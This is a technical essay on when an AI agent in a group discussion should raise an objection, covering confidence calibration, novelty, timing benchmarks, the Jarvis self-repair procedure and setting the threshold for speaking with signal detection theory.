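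A developer can correct an agent's stated confidence by recording how its past objections turned out. If objections the agent rated at 90% were right 60% of the time, it should use 0.6 as p for the next objection it rates at 90%. This requires many objections whose outcomes people have checked, and one channel may produce only a few each month. The correction also cannot make the scores better at separating right objections from wrong ones. GPT's estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' test barely distinguished working changes from failing ones, so correcting them would give almost every change a probability near 35%.

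### Novelty

An agent can search the transcript for earlier mentions of its point, but people rarely use the same words. If the objection is that a vendor's contract doesn't guarantee the return of data, someone who asked "what happens when we leave them?" may have already raised it without mentioning data, return or contract.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) shows how hard it is to avoid repeating what people have already said. It describes a system that looks for unacknowledged limitations in scientific papers. Five "skeptic" agents each look for one type of problem, such as weak methods or missing details. Another agent defends the paper, the skeptic revises or withdraws its claim, and a moderator rules on the result. A final review compares the surviving claims. The prompts tell the skeptics to ignore limitations that the paper states.

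About 40% of the system's claims matched a limitation that reviewers or later papers had reported. The researchers sorted 100 of the unmatched claims by hand:

| Why the claim did not match | Share |
|---|---|
| A real limitation, but more specific than the recorded one | 40% |
| A plausible limitation that nobody had recorded | 27% |
| A limitation that the paper had already acknowledged | 20% |
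| A mistake | 13% |

If the sample is representative, about 12% of the system's claims repeated something the authors had already written. The researchers trace many of these repetitions to acknowledgements that were loosely worded or scattered across several paragraphs. The system also worked from only 12,000 characters of each paper, so it may not have seen some acknowledgements. Because the researchers were judging their own system, the 27% they called plausible may be too high. Even so, repetition was more common than factual error, and a chat spread over several weeks is less orderly than a paper with a section on its limitations.

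The group may also have considered a point and rejected it. The transcript may show little of this, perhaps only "Legal is happy with the exit terms", and the discussion may have taken place in another channel. The agent needs to know why the group rejected the point. If the lawyer approved a draft that contained the guarantee and the supplier later removed it, the objection is new again. If nothing has changed since the lawyer's review, the agent would only be reopening a settled question.

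The novelty n depends on whether the group would take account of the point without the agent's help. A fact that one member knows but never mentions can therefore still be novel to the group, as each person's reluctance was in the Abilene story.

A transcript can't show what people know privately. Two groups could exchange exactly the same messages about the supplier, even though someone in one group settled the return of the data by phone that morning and nobody in the other has thought about it. An agent that reads only the messages has to give both groups the same n, however capable it is. ProACT's labels have the same gap, because the models and students who made them saw only the conversations. Records of who has opened the contract can help a little, and asking one person directly can reveal more.

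In the peer review study, about 26% of the AI criticisms had no match in any human review. Of these, 82% were correct, compared with 84% of the criticisms that a human had also made. Among the correct criticisms, 58% of the unmatched ones were highly significant, compared with 64% of the matched ones. So the human reviewers' silence hardly lowered p, probably because even experts check different things. On average, one human reviewer had raised only about 26% of the points in another's review of the same paper.

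### The three tests applied to the database

The inconsistency in the database's name has the best evidence, because the agent can quote the two documents side by side, but it matters too little to justify an interruption.

The missing guarantee matters far more, but the evidence for it is weaker. The agent infers that the guarantee is missing because it has found no clause about the return of data. The mistaken complaint about the air pollution paper also relied on an inference from absence. A clause allowing the supplier to delete all data when the agreement ends would be stronger evidence, because the agent could quote it. The agent should check whether the contract refers to a document it has not read. If the contents page lists a "Schedule 3: Exit arrangements" and the agent does not have that schedule, p might fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The expected benefit of objecting would then be eight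 hours, still well above the hour and 20 minutes it would use.

To judge novelty, the agent can search the channel for "exit", "export", "leaving" and "termination" as well as "return of data". Suppose it finds a message from last week in which one of the five wrote that the exit terms were sorted. That might refer to the data or only to the notice period, so the agent might lower n from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected benefit would then be 96 minutes, only slightly more than the cost. If the same person had settled the matter by phone and written nothing, the agent would have no reason to lower n from 0.5.

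## Choosing the moment and letting the group correct itself first

An agent can raise a point at a bad moment even if the point is important, well supported and new to the group. Speaking too early pulls people away from a subject they haven't finished, but if the agent waits too long, they will have already decided. The agent should wait whenever waiting is worth more than speaking now. To apply this rule, it has to recognize a good moment as it arrives and judge how long to give people to correct themselves.

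### How well models choose the moment

*When Should AI Chime In?* tests this with a benchmark called PITCH, in which the AI is given a message and only has to decide when to send it. For the benchmark, 89 people, many of them from universities, held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four. Some groups planned a trip or an event, and others discussed a research question. The conversations were unscripted and lasted 15–25 minutes each.

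Afterward, the participants reread their conversations and wrote 384 messages containing facts that could have helped, such as how long the train from Boston to New York takes. For each message, members of the group separately marked the turn (one person's contribution) it should ideally follow and the range of turns in which it would have been acceptable. They could also answer that it should not appear at all, but did so in only 44 of the 1,091 judgments. They then saw one another's answers and could revise their own. They kept the same ideal turn in 85% of the judgments they revisited.

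People agreed more about which turns were acceptable than about which was ideal. For 77% of the messages, at least one turn was acceptable to everyone, but everyone chose the same ideal turn for only 30%. Some messages fit in more than one place, such as a suggestion about snacks that would have worked when food first came up and again when the group returned to it much later. An agent therefore doesn't need to find the one perfect moment, although the range acceptable to everyone was typically only three turns long.

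The researchers tested 15 models, most with reasoning both on and off, in three versions of the task. In the live version, the model saw one turn at a time and decided after each whether to send the message. It could not take the message back. In the lookahead version, it could see the next five turns before deciding. In the hindsight version, it read the whole transcript and picked a turn. People recruited online, who had not taken part in the conversations, also did the live version.

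| Who chose the turn | Matched someone's ideal turn | Fell in someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, with five turns of lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, with the whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| A random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Most of the models' live mistakes came from speaking too soon. They sent the message before anyone's acceptable range had begun in 46.4% of cases, and after everyone's had ended in only 1.0%. On average, they spoke 27% of the way through the conversation, whereas participants wanted the message about halfway through. Letting the models see five turns ahead helped little, probably because their live placements were 11 turns early on average.

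Even a fairly careful agent would make many of these mistakes, because it decides again after every turn and one wrong decision is enough. Suppose a message will not be welcome for another 20 turns, and the agent has a 3% chance of sending it by mistake after each turn. The agent will then speak too early about 46% of the time. To bring that below 10%, it would have to cut the chance of a mistake to about 0.5% per turn.

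Another possible cause is that the models usually considered only whether a message was relevant. The researchers used a language model to classify the reasons given in 4,349 live runs. About 93% of the justifications for speaking were based only on the message's relevance, 7% were based on this being the right moment, and 0.14% included any consideration of waiting. Relevance is a poor guide to timing, since a warning about a supplier's contract is relevant from the moment somebody names the supplier. However, the researchers may have encouraged this reasoning by asking in the prompt whether to insert each message "now".

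The comparison with people is also imperfect. People could earn a bonus for choosing a turn in the acceptable range, and the researchers excluded those who seemed to pick the first turns without reading. Without that exclusion, the share of human placements that came too early would probably have been higher than 39.7%. Individual models also varied widely. In the live version, Gemini 3.6 Flash matched an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, well above the human average, while gpt-oss-120b did so 6.2% of the time. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

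PITCH's messages are helpful facts, and few are objections to a group's plan. People may want to hear an objection sooner than a restaurant tip, because an objection can save them work. The participants also gave their preferences afterward, knowing how the conversation had gone, and nobody sent the messages. The benchmark therefore can't measure whether a well-timed message would have improved the discussion.

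Other tests have found the opposite fault, with agents staying silent when they should speak. *When2Speak* (2026) trained four models to decide when to speak in group conversations. They wrongly interrupted less than 1% of the time but missed 74–79% of the moments when they should have spoken. *Speak for Me* (2026), which tests agents that attend meetings on someone's behalf, also reports that silence was the main failure. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. PITCH gives the model a finished message and repeatedly asks whether to send it, while an agent standing in for someone has to notice that there is something to say. A developer therefore can't assume which way an agent will err.

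In *Speak for Me*, giving the models more of the raw transcript was not enough to solve the problem, but keeping a structured record of the meeting's state reduced it. An agent that waits before objecting needs such a record to remember its objection and notice when someone else has dealt with it.

### How people correct one another

People already give each other time to fix mistakes. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) found in recordings of everyday talk that speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Listeners usually let the speaker finish, and often wait a moment longer. When they step in, they tend to point out the problem and let the speaker fix it. In one recording, someone says it is about three o'clock. The listener asks for the time again and then remarks that it seemed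 earlier, and the first speaker changes the answer to two.

Listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, and they often soften a correction with "I think" or turn it into a question. Nearly all repairs begin within three turns, counting the one that contains the problem. Once the discussion has moved a few turns past an error, the group is much less likely to return to it unaided, which gives an agent a rough limit on how long to wait.

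*The intersection of turn-taking and repair* (Kendrick, 2015) measured the pauses in 169 cases where a listener raised a problem with what someone had just said. The most common pause was about 700 milliseconds, compared with 300 before the answer to a yes-or-no question. Listeners may wait partly out of courtesy, but they also use the time to work out what they heard. Outright corrections came without the extra delay, although only 12 were timed. Nine of the 14 corrections in the full collection concerned names or numbers. People may therefore limit corrections mainly by choosing which errors to correct, and correct a wrong number quickly once they have decided to.

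*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* found that listeners prompted one of these repairs about every 1.4 minutes in 48.5 hours of conversation across several languages. Most of these repairs deal with a word someone misheard or didn't understand, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a group will notice that its plan depends on a false claim.

In these studies, self-correction means that the speaker fixes the error. Which member of the group fixes it makes no difference to an agent deciding whether to object, so the rest of this section uses *self-correction* to mean any repair the group makes without outside help.

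### How Jarvis decides to speak

*Jarvis* describes a speech agent of the same name that follows a procedure for holding back in this way. The agent joins a Zoom meeting, follows the discussion of a document it received beforehand, and speaks if the group misses or misstates a fact and doesn't correct itself. A small language model interprets what people say, and rule-based code checks the model's conclusions, so a single mistaken judgment by the model should not be enough to make the agent speak.

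Jarvis first divides the document into numbered sentences. After each turn, other than brief acknowledgements such as "yeah", a component called the monitor assigns one of six statuses to what the person said. In the hypothetical examples below, Jarvis follows the database discussion with the supplier's contract as its document.

| Status | Example | Possible reason to speak? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | Someone gives the notice period as 30 days, but the contract specifies 90 | Yes |
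| Missing fact | Nobody can remember the length of the contract, which the first page states | Yes |
| Misattribution | Someone cites the contract's promise of weekend support, but it contains no such promise | Yes |
| On track | Someone correctly states the price | No |
| Off topic | People arrange their next meeting | No |
| Unanswerable from the document | Someone asks where the supplier keeps its backups, and the contract mentions backups but no location | No |

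When the status gives Jarvis a possible reason to speak, the monitor also names the *claim*, or point at issue, in a short phrase such as "the contract's notice period". If the document contains the right answer, the monitor copies it and gives the numbers of up to three sentences that support it. The code adds the claim to a ledger of open problems. If a later turn raises the same point in different words, the code matches it to the existing entry by similarity in meaning.

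Each entry has a *persistence count*, which starts at one and rises each time the monitor detects the same problem again. The count stays the same if a turn is about something else, and resets to zero if the group discusses the point in that turn without a problem. Jarvis can speak only after the count reaches a threshold, normally two.

Meanwhile, the *self-repair check* uses the same language model to look for signs that people have solved any of the open problems. The code then checks that the right answer appears in the last three turns, with any numbers matching exactly. Repeating the error, asking a question or saying they don't remember doesn't count. A retraction is enough for a misattribution, since there is no right figure to look for.

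Jarvis can speak about a claim only if the claim has persisted, nobody has resolved it, Jarvis has not already dealt with it, and it is not in a *cooldown*, which is the six turns after Jarvis or a participant addresses it. If someone repeats the error after the cooldown, Jarvis can correct it again.

Finally, Jarvis must cite at least one numbered sentence from the document to correct a fact or supply a missing one. The code discards the message if it can't match the citation to the document. Jarvis can point out a misattribution without a citation, because there is no sentence to cite for something the document doesn't contain.

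Suppose one of the five people says that the notice period is 30 days. The monitor flags the claim as incorrect and finds the sentence that gives the period as 90 days. The claim enters the ledger with a count of one, and Jarvis stays silent.

If the next person says that 30 days' notice would let them leave by March, the monitor detects the same error and the count reaches two. Nobody has given the right figure, so Jarvis prepares a correction of at most 25 words. It waits for about two seconds of silence, then says that the contract requires 90 days' notice and cites the page. The six-turn cooldown begins. If somebody talks over Jarvis for half a second, Jarvis stops speaking.

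If the next person only says "let me think", the count stays at one. If the first speaker then corrects the figure to 90 days, the self-repair check marks the problem as solved by the group. The code finds "90" in the recent turns and closes the claim, so Jarvis never interrupts.

The procedure can fail if the next person says "Great, so we can leave quickly." This relies on the wrong notice period without repeating it, so the monitor may not detect the error again. If nobody mentions the notice period for ten turns, the code drops the claim from the ledger, even though the group has by then based part of its plan on an error that Jarvis noticed immediately.

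Each cooldown applies to one claim, so it doesn't limit how often Jarvis speaks overall. A cooldown on all objections would, but it could also stop an agent from raising the missing guarantee because it had just pointed out the inconsistent name. If a developer does add a general cooldown, the agent should be able to override it when the potential loss is large or a decision is imminent.

### How well Jarvis's waiting works

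The researchers first tested Jarvis on synthetic conversations about 180 papers on human-computer interaction. They planted 4,320 events, including errors, questions and self-corrections. Jarvis intervened on 77% of the 720 errors that nobody corrected and 91% of the 1,800 information gaps. More than 95% of those interventions were at least partly correct.

Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of cases where people had already corrected their own error or answered their own question. When the researchers removed both the waiting and the self-repair check, Jarvis stayed silent on just 16% of the self-corrected errors, and in 80% of cases it spoke before people had corrected themselves.

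However, the test suited Jarvis's settings. Every planted self-correction came exactly two turns after the error, and the noncommittal reply in between was unlikely to raise the count. In a real discussion, someone might repeat the error before another person corrects it, and Jarvis would then often object first.

Waiting also caused some of the misses. Jarvis stayed silent on 166 of the uncorrected errors. In 64 of these cases, the monitor detected no problem. In 44, it detected the error, but the code required a second detection, which never came. A threshold of one would have avoided that failure but interrupted more self-corrections.

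In the live study, 23 people took part in 14 Zoom sessions, each discussing one of two papers. A researcher led every session and made deliberate errors, and the participants made errors of their own. The researchers counted 223 moments when Jarvis had a reason to speak and recorded who responded first.

| Reason to speak | Total | Jarvis responded first | A person responded first | Nobody responded |
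|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 84 | 52 | 10 | 22 |
| Participants' own error | 32 | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| Question or gap | 107 | 84 | 5 | 18 |

Jarvis was the first to respond to about 60% of both planted and spontaneous errors, a smaller share than in the synthetic test. The similar rates suggest that the researcher had not simply planted errors that were easy to catch. Of the 164 interventions Jarvis prepared, 148 were fully correct, 15 were partly correct, and one, which it never delivered, was wrong.

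People corrected only about 12% of the errors before Jarvis did. They might have corrected more without it, since it normally gave them only a turn or two to do so. But they corrected only 14 of the 45 errors that Jarvis never responded to. Many of the errors concerned details deep in a paper, which participants were unlikely to remember, so a group discussing its own work might do much better.

The researchers also tried thresholds of one and three. Jarvis prepared 40 interventions at the lower threshold and 20 at the higher one, but participants' ratings showed no clear preference. Everyone tried the settings in the same order, so their growing familiarity with the agent may have affected the ratings.

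Jarvis's points could also become redundant or irrelevant between the decision to speak and the moment of speaking. In some parts of the study, Jarvis raised a virtual hand and waited for permission, which more participants preferred to unprompted speech. The median wait was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits exceeded 50 seconds. In ten cases, a person stated the fact while Jarvis was waiting or about to speak, and Jarvis then repeated it. In another session, it explained how a device sends audio after the group had moved on to a survey. An agent should therefore check again just before it speaks that its point is still new and useful.

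### Why facts are easier than judgments

Jarvis's procedure depends on having an answer people can look up. If the contract says 90 days, the agent can tell that the group has corrected itself when somebody says "90". A developer can also count the agent's mistakes without asking anyone's opinion.

Suppose the objection is instead that moving the database in one weekend is too ambitious. The contract can't settle that, and the group may discuss the risk for ten minutes without anyone saying a particular word that resolves it. If someone says "I'm a bit worried about the weekend" and the talk then turns to price, the group may have accepted the risk or may have forgotten to come back to it. A self-repair check designed for facts can't tell which happened.

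When the objection is a judgment, a better test of self-correction is whether the group has considered the reason behind it. The agent might check whether someone has named the risk and whether the group has changed the plan, given a reason for keeping it, or knowingly accepted the risk. This would be less accurate than matching a number because it depends on how the agent interprets the discussion. The agent should also wait longer than two turns when people are debating the question, since that debate is how they would find the fault themselves.

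Some judgments rest on facts the agent can check. If the plan assumes copying the data takes 10 hours, but last month's test took 30, the agent can mention the test result and let the group decide whether a weekend is still enough. People can then verify the result instead of arguing over whose estimate is better.

Even for facts, Jarvis handles only part of the problem. It responds to what people say about a document, so if nobody mentions the return of the data, it has nothing to correct. If someone asks whether the company would get its data back and the contract doesn't cover this, the status is probably "unanswerable from the document", and Jarvis would usually say nothing. But the group needs to know that the contract doesn't answer the question. Jarvis would do better if someone wrongly said the contract guaranteed the data's return, because that is a misattribution.

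Jarvis also doesn't consider how much an error matters. One planted error gave an app 207 accessibility reviews instead of 203, a difference that might not affect any decision. An agent that combined Jarvis's checks with an estimate of the harm from leaving an error uncorrected could let such errors pass.

### When waiting is wrong

Waiting wastes more time once people start building on an error. Suppose the five people are drafting a schedule around the wrong notice period and will have to redo it. Each minute the agent waits wastes five person-minutes. If an interruption takes 40 person-minutes and there is a 12% chance that the group will correct itself, waiting avoids about five person-minutes of interruption on average, so the agent should wait no more than about a minute. If the interruption would take only a few seconds, waiting saves even less.

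The main reason to wait before making a simple correction is probably social. One participant in the live study found being corrected "over and over" about the paper "a little embarrassing". People may find it easier to fix a slip themselves, and a pause gives them that chance. This reason weakens as more people rely on the error, because a late correction can embarrass everyone who has repeated it.

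An agent should therefore treat people's reliance on an error as evidence that the problem has persisted. They might use a wrong figure in a calculation, take on a task because of it, or set a date that depends on it. Such reliance makes speaking more urgent, but Jarvis's persistence count, which rises when people restate an error, can miss it.

Waiting is also wrong when someone is about to do something the group can't undo. If a member writes "I'll sign it now", the agent should object at once, even if it noticed the fault only a moment ago. In Jarvis's terms, the threshold should fall to one, with no cooldown. If the evidence is weak, the agent can ask for a short delay while it checks, which may take less time than a full discussion.

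An agent that counts only turns can easily overlook this danger in written channels. Two turns might take ten seconds in a lively chat, or a whole weekend if the second message arrives on Monday. The person with authority to sign may also sign without posting first. The agent therefore needs a time limit as well as a turn limit, and it should set both according to when the group is likely to act. It should also keep an important claim in its ledger until the decision, however long the group talks about something else.

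When nothing is urgent, the end of a piece of work is often a good time to speak. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed programmers for five days as they used an assistant that offered unrequested help. They engaged with 52% of the offers made when they were committing code (recording a finished set of changes). They engaged with 31% of those made just after they had rejected one of the AI's edits, and dismissed 62%. Only 39 offers came after a rejected edit, and the programmers were working alone, so the result is only suggestive for groups.

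The best time for an agent to object is at a natural break before the group approves a decision, such as when people finish discussing a contract and turn to the schedule. By the end of the discussion, the group may have made a binding decision, which is usually harder to reverse than a programmer's commit.

The agent should raise the missing guarantee at the next such break if it is a minute or two away and nobody is about to sign. It shouldn't wait longer for an ideal moment, because the group might decide first. If the group is already asking for final approval, the agent should speak immediately.

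## Setting the threshold for speaking

An agent that has found a possible fault and a suitable moment to speak must still decide whether its objection is strong enough to raise. Suppose it scores its best objection after every message and speaks if the score passes a threshold. Real faults will tend to score higher than imaginary ones, but the scores will overlap, so with any threshold the agent will raise some objections it should have withheld and withhold some it should have raised.

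### Signal detection theory

Engineers had developed *signal detection theory* by the mid-1950s to pick out radar signals from noise, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with glaucoma, a disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have pressures from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 must come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 could come from either.

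If a doctor diagnoses glaucoma at a reading of 30 or above, some diseased eyes will fall below the threshold and some healthy eyes above it. Lowering the threshold to 20 catches more of the disease but misdiagnoses more healthy eyes. Moving the threshold can only reduce one error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the doctor needs a better test, whose readings for healthy and diseased eyes overlap less.

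A moment in a discussion is *faulty* if it contains a real fault the group has not noticed. To leave redundant objections aside for now, we assume that every other moment is *sound*, meaning it contains no fault. Recall depends only on the faulty moments. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound moments at which the agent objects. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate.

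A separate measure of how well the scores distinguish faulty moments from sound ones doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty moment scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect scores give 100%. The 71% for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's ranking of mathematical conjectures is this type of measure.

### The best threshold

The *likelihood ratio* of a score is how likely that score is at a faulty moment, divided by how likely it is at a sound one. In the glaucoma example, the ratio is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about one-half at a pressure of 20. If b is the base rate, the agent should speak when

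likelihood ratio > (1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first term on the right is the odds against a fault before the agent has looked at the evidence, so the rarer faults are, the stronger the evidence has to be. The second term lowers the strength of evidence required when a missed fault would do a lot of harm and raises it when a false alarm would. This is the break-even probability rewritten to separate the frequency of faults from the evidence in the case at hand.

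Suppose one moment in 100 is faulty and the other figures are those of the database example. A false alarm wastes 90 person-minutes. A miss loses the objection's net benefit, about 39 hours for a fault that would waste 200 hours. The agent should then object if its score is at least 3.8 times as likely at a faulty moment as at a sound one. For a fault that would waste ten hours, a miss loses only 80 minutes, and the required ratio rises to about 111. In a careless group where one moment in ten contained such a fault, the ratio would fall to about 10.

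### Why the false-alarm rate matters most

The table shows three thresholds for an invented agent over 1,000 decision moments, ten of them faulty.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 5% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.5% | 8 | About 5 | 62% |
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 5 | About 1 | 83% |

The loose agent's 5% false-alarm rate applies to 990 sound moments, while its 90% recall applies to only ten faulty ones, so about five in six of its objections are wrong. Catching all ten faults would raise its precision only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, with recall still at 90%, would raise precision to 65%.

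The problem gets worse as faults get rarer. If only five of the 1,000 moments were faulty, the middle threshold's precision would drop from 62% to 45%, although the agent would be just as good at telling faulty moments from sound ones. A developer who tests an agent on transcripts full of planted errors can easily overestimate how well it will do with a competent team.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. Even if the software flagged all 20, only about 2% of its alarms would be real if it also flagged one in 1,000 harmless records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records.

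An agent can raise the base rate of faults by making fewer decisions. If it checks for faults only at natural breaks, it might face 100 decision moments instead of 1,000, with the same ten faults to find. The loose threshold would then give about five false alarms and a precision of 67%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a longer passage gives the agent more chances to imagine a fault. The agent might also find some faults only after the group has acted on them.

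### How one company reduced its false alarms

MagicSchool AI, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 automated evaluators to check its products' output. Each is a language model with written criteria for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or unearned praise, and its flags go to human analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that when real failures became rare, the evaluators flagged 140,000 failures over six months, and a second model could not confirm 94% of them.

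The team rewrote many of the criteria so that only clear, material failures counted, and chose the best model for each evaluator. For 16 of the evaluators, it also ran the model three to five times and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. It then tested every evaluator on the same 2,482 synthetic cases, which produced about 52,000 verdicts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
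| Flags that pointed to real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| False-alarm rate per verdict | About 7.6% | About 0.09% |

The false-alarm rate fell to about one in 1,200, but half the remaining flags were still wrong because real failures were rare. The number of correct flags also rose, which a stricter threshold alone could not have caused. The new criteria and models must have made the evaluators better at recognizing failures, unless the increase came from a change in how flags were checked, since only the later flags were all checked by hand.

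Repeating the runs seems to have reduced the flags less than the new criteria did. In an early trial on three evaluators, going from one run to three cut the flags by about 40%, whereas the full set of changes cut them by 98%.

To check that they had not simply silenced the evaluators, Rohlfs and colleagues also wrote 570 cases with severe, obvious failures. The final evaluators caught all of them. But some evaluators had only 12 such cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true recall as low as about 74%. Nobody measured recall on moderate failures, where strict criteria are most likely to cause misses. The team also chose its settings and reported its results on the same 2,482 cases, so the evaluators may do worse on new ones.

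### Asking the model to rate its own contribution

The simplest way to produce a score is to ask a language model for one. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that forms several possible contributions after each message or ten-second pause, then rates from 1 to 5 how motivated it is to express each one. The rating criteria came from interviews with 24 people about why they had spoken or held back in group chats. They include relevance, urgency, originality and whether the contribution fills a gap in what people know.

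The model has to give reasons for speaking and for staying silent before it rates a contribution. The researchers found that this made it less likely to overrate its ideas. They also use the probabilities the model assigns to each rating, so a score can be 4.1 instead of 4. The agent has one threshold for speaking when anyone may take the next turn and another for interrupting when somebody else has been asked to speak.

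The score rises by 2% for each step the agent stays silent, on the theory that people who have been quiet for a while want to join in. This would be a mistake in an objecting agent, because after ten steps an objection rated 3.3 would reach 4.0 with no new evidence.

The researchers generated 100 casual conversations among AI participants, half using this method and half using a model that predicted who would speak next. Ten people compared pairs of conversations and preferred the new method 82% of the time. Then 12 people, in pairs, chatted on Slack with three versions of the agent. Six liked the moderately active version best, four preferred the one that talked constantly, and two preferred the most selective one. Seven called the most selective version the worst.

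These conversations were about hobbies, travel and weekends, where an unnecessary remark does little harm and silence seems unfriendly. A group deciding on a contract could easily prefer silence to an unnecessary remark. The tests also measured whether people enjoyed the conversation, and people can enjoy talking with an agent that is wrong about the contract. Liu and colleagues set their thresholds by trial and error and list this as a limitation. Their tests don't show how likely a remark rated 4.1 is to be right.

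### Training a model to speak or stay silent

A developer can instead train a model on examples of when to speak. For *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write discussions based on questions from Yahoo! Answers, a former question-and-answer site. Each discussion included exactly one contribution from an AI assistant, such as a correction or a definition. They trained one model to produce either a contribution or a silence symbol after each human turn. They also tried a much smaller classifier that decides whether to speak and calls a larger model only when it needs a message.

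On held-out discussions, the single model stayed silent at 96.6% of the turns where it should have, compared with 93.2% for the small classifier and 81.7% for a model with no special training. The classifier was about five times faster than the single model, which matters for an agent that has to decide after every message, but it would wrongly interrupt about twice as often. Over 990 turns that needed no objection, the classifier would interrupt about 68 times and the single model about 34 times. A program that never spoke would score 100% on this test, and Patel and colleagues did not report how often either model spoke when it should have.

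*When2Speak* measured both errors. Its models that rarely interrupted but missed about three-quarters of their chances to speak had to decide whether to send a message and also write it. Models trained only to choose between speaking and silence spoke more often. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The last two columns, calculated from its error rates, give the share of its contributions that would be warranted in the test, where about 13% of turns called for a contribution, and in a discussion where only 1% did.

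| Training | Missed chances to speak | Wrong interruptions | Warranted, test | Warranted, at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 73% | 15% | 1% |
| On examples | 52% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| On examples, then by reward | 19% | 23% | 35% | 3% |

Reward training cut the misses sharply but made the model interrupt five times as often. Quadrupling the reward's extra penalty for interrupting didn't reduce interruptions. One likely cause is that speaking was correct in half the training examples. The researchers chose this mix because the model learned never to speak when the proportions were realistic. They recommend training the model first, then adjusting the threshold on the probability it assigns to speaking, using conversations it has not seen.

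The adjustment can be large. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier, trained on equal numbers of faulty and sound moments, gives a 90% chance of a fault, or odds of nine to one. If only 1% of real moments are faulty, the odds become nine to 99, or a chance of about 8%. A developer who uses the 90% as p will make the agent object far too often.

Both datasets are synthetic, which limits what can be learned from them. In both cases, the model writing the discussions was instructed to include a clear trigger for the assistant's contribution, but real faults often come without one. The labels record where the model placed a contribution, and no group confirmed that it wanted one there.

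The models that wrote the conversations in *When2Speak* also determined how often the assistant speaks. The assistant is silent throughout only 2.8% of the conversations, whereas many real discussions need no objection. Just 17% of the conversations were designed around correcting a factual error. A model may learn some of the manners of group conversation from such data, but a developer still needs real discussions to set a threshold for objections.

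### Using explicit rules

Rules can replace a score or supplement one. Jarvis, for example, speaks only if an error has persisted, nobody has corrected it and the document supports the correction. Rules can also reduce false alarms, as MagicSchool's criterion for excessive praise shows. The original version flagged any response with at least three phrases of strong praise close together, so it flagged teachers' assistants that were merely warm. Under the final version, a response fails only if the evaluator can quote a problem that is unmistakable on a careful first reading, dominates the response and fits a listed type of flattery.

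Similar conditions for an objection might be that the agent can cite its evidence, the group is relying on the claim, nobody has dealt with the point, and the decision would change if the claim were wrong. People can read and debate such rules, which is hard to do with a trained classifier.

But every added condition also blocks some objections about real faults. If four conditions each independently let through 90% of these objections, only 66% pass all four. The rule about citing evidence would block many objections about missing clauses, perhaps including the one about the database contract. A language model usually has to judge whether each condition holds, so its misjudgments make the rules less reliable.

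Rules work best for excluding objections that nobody would want, such as repetitions. A score can then rank the rest. The developer has to find out what the score means in a particular group, whichever method produces it.

### Calibrating the threshold with the group

The safest way to start is to run the agent silently for a few weeks. After each message, it records the objection it would have made, the score, the time and its estimate of the loss. Nobody sees these objections during the discussion, so a poor threshold wastes no one's time. Novelty can also be estimated from the later messages, by counting how often somebody else raised the point before the group decided.

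Members then label a sample of the moments. For each, they should answer separately whether the fault was real, whether the group was already dealing with it, and whether they would have wanted the agent to raise it. A single yes-or-no question would not distinguish a false alarm from a correct objection too trivial to mention. At least two people should label each moment, since even scientists reviewing the same paper often disagreed about which criticisms mattered.

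Swets and colleagues warn that the system under test should not influence the judgment of what is true. Labelers should therefore not see the agent's score, and should look for faults in a passage before reading the agent's objection. They should also use only what the group knew at the time to judge whether an objection was worth raising. Otherwise they may call a warning valuable only because the plan happened to fail.

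The sample has to include moments when the agent found nothing worth saying, or it will contain no misses. But faults are rare, so labeling moments purely at random is inefficient. A random 1,000 moments might contain only ten faults, and if the agent caught eight of them, that would be compatible with a true recall from about 44% to 97%.

A better method is to label every high-scoring moment and a random sample of the rest. If the agent gives 60 moments a high score and members label 200 of the other 940, each of those 200 represents 4.7 moments, so one fault among them would count as almost five misses. The estimate of recall remains rough, but the labeling is most thorough where the threshold is likely to be.

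With the labels, the developer can calculate precision and recall at every threshold and plot one against the other. The loose, middle and strict thresholds in the earlier table would be three points on this curve. The developer can then use the costs from the database example to see which of the three is best for a fault of a given size.

| Loss if the group acts on the fault | Best choice |
|---|---|
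| Under about 5 hours | Stay silent |
| 5–13 hours | Strict threshold |
| 13–340 hours | Middle threshold |
| Over about 340 hours | Loose threshold |

The missing guarantee, at 200 hours, falls under the middle threshold. The calculation assumes that faults of every size are equally common and that the heed rate stays at 40%, however often the agent is wrong. A group would probably stop listening to an agent that was wrong five times out of six, so the loose threshold should be a last resort.

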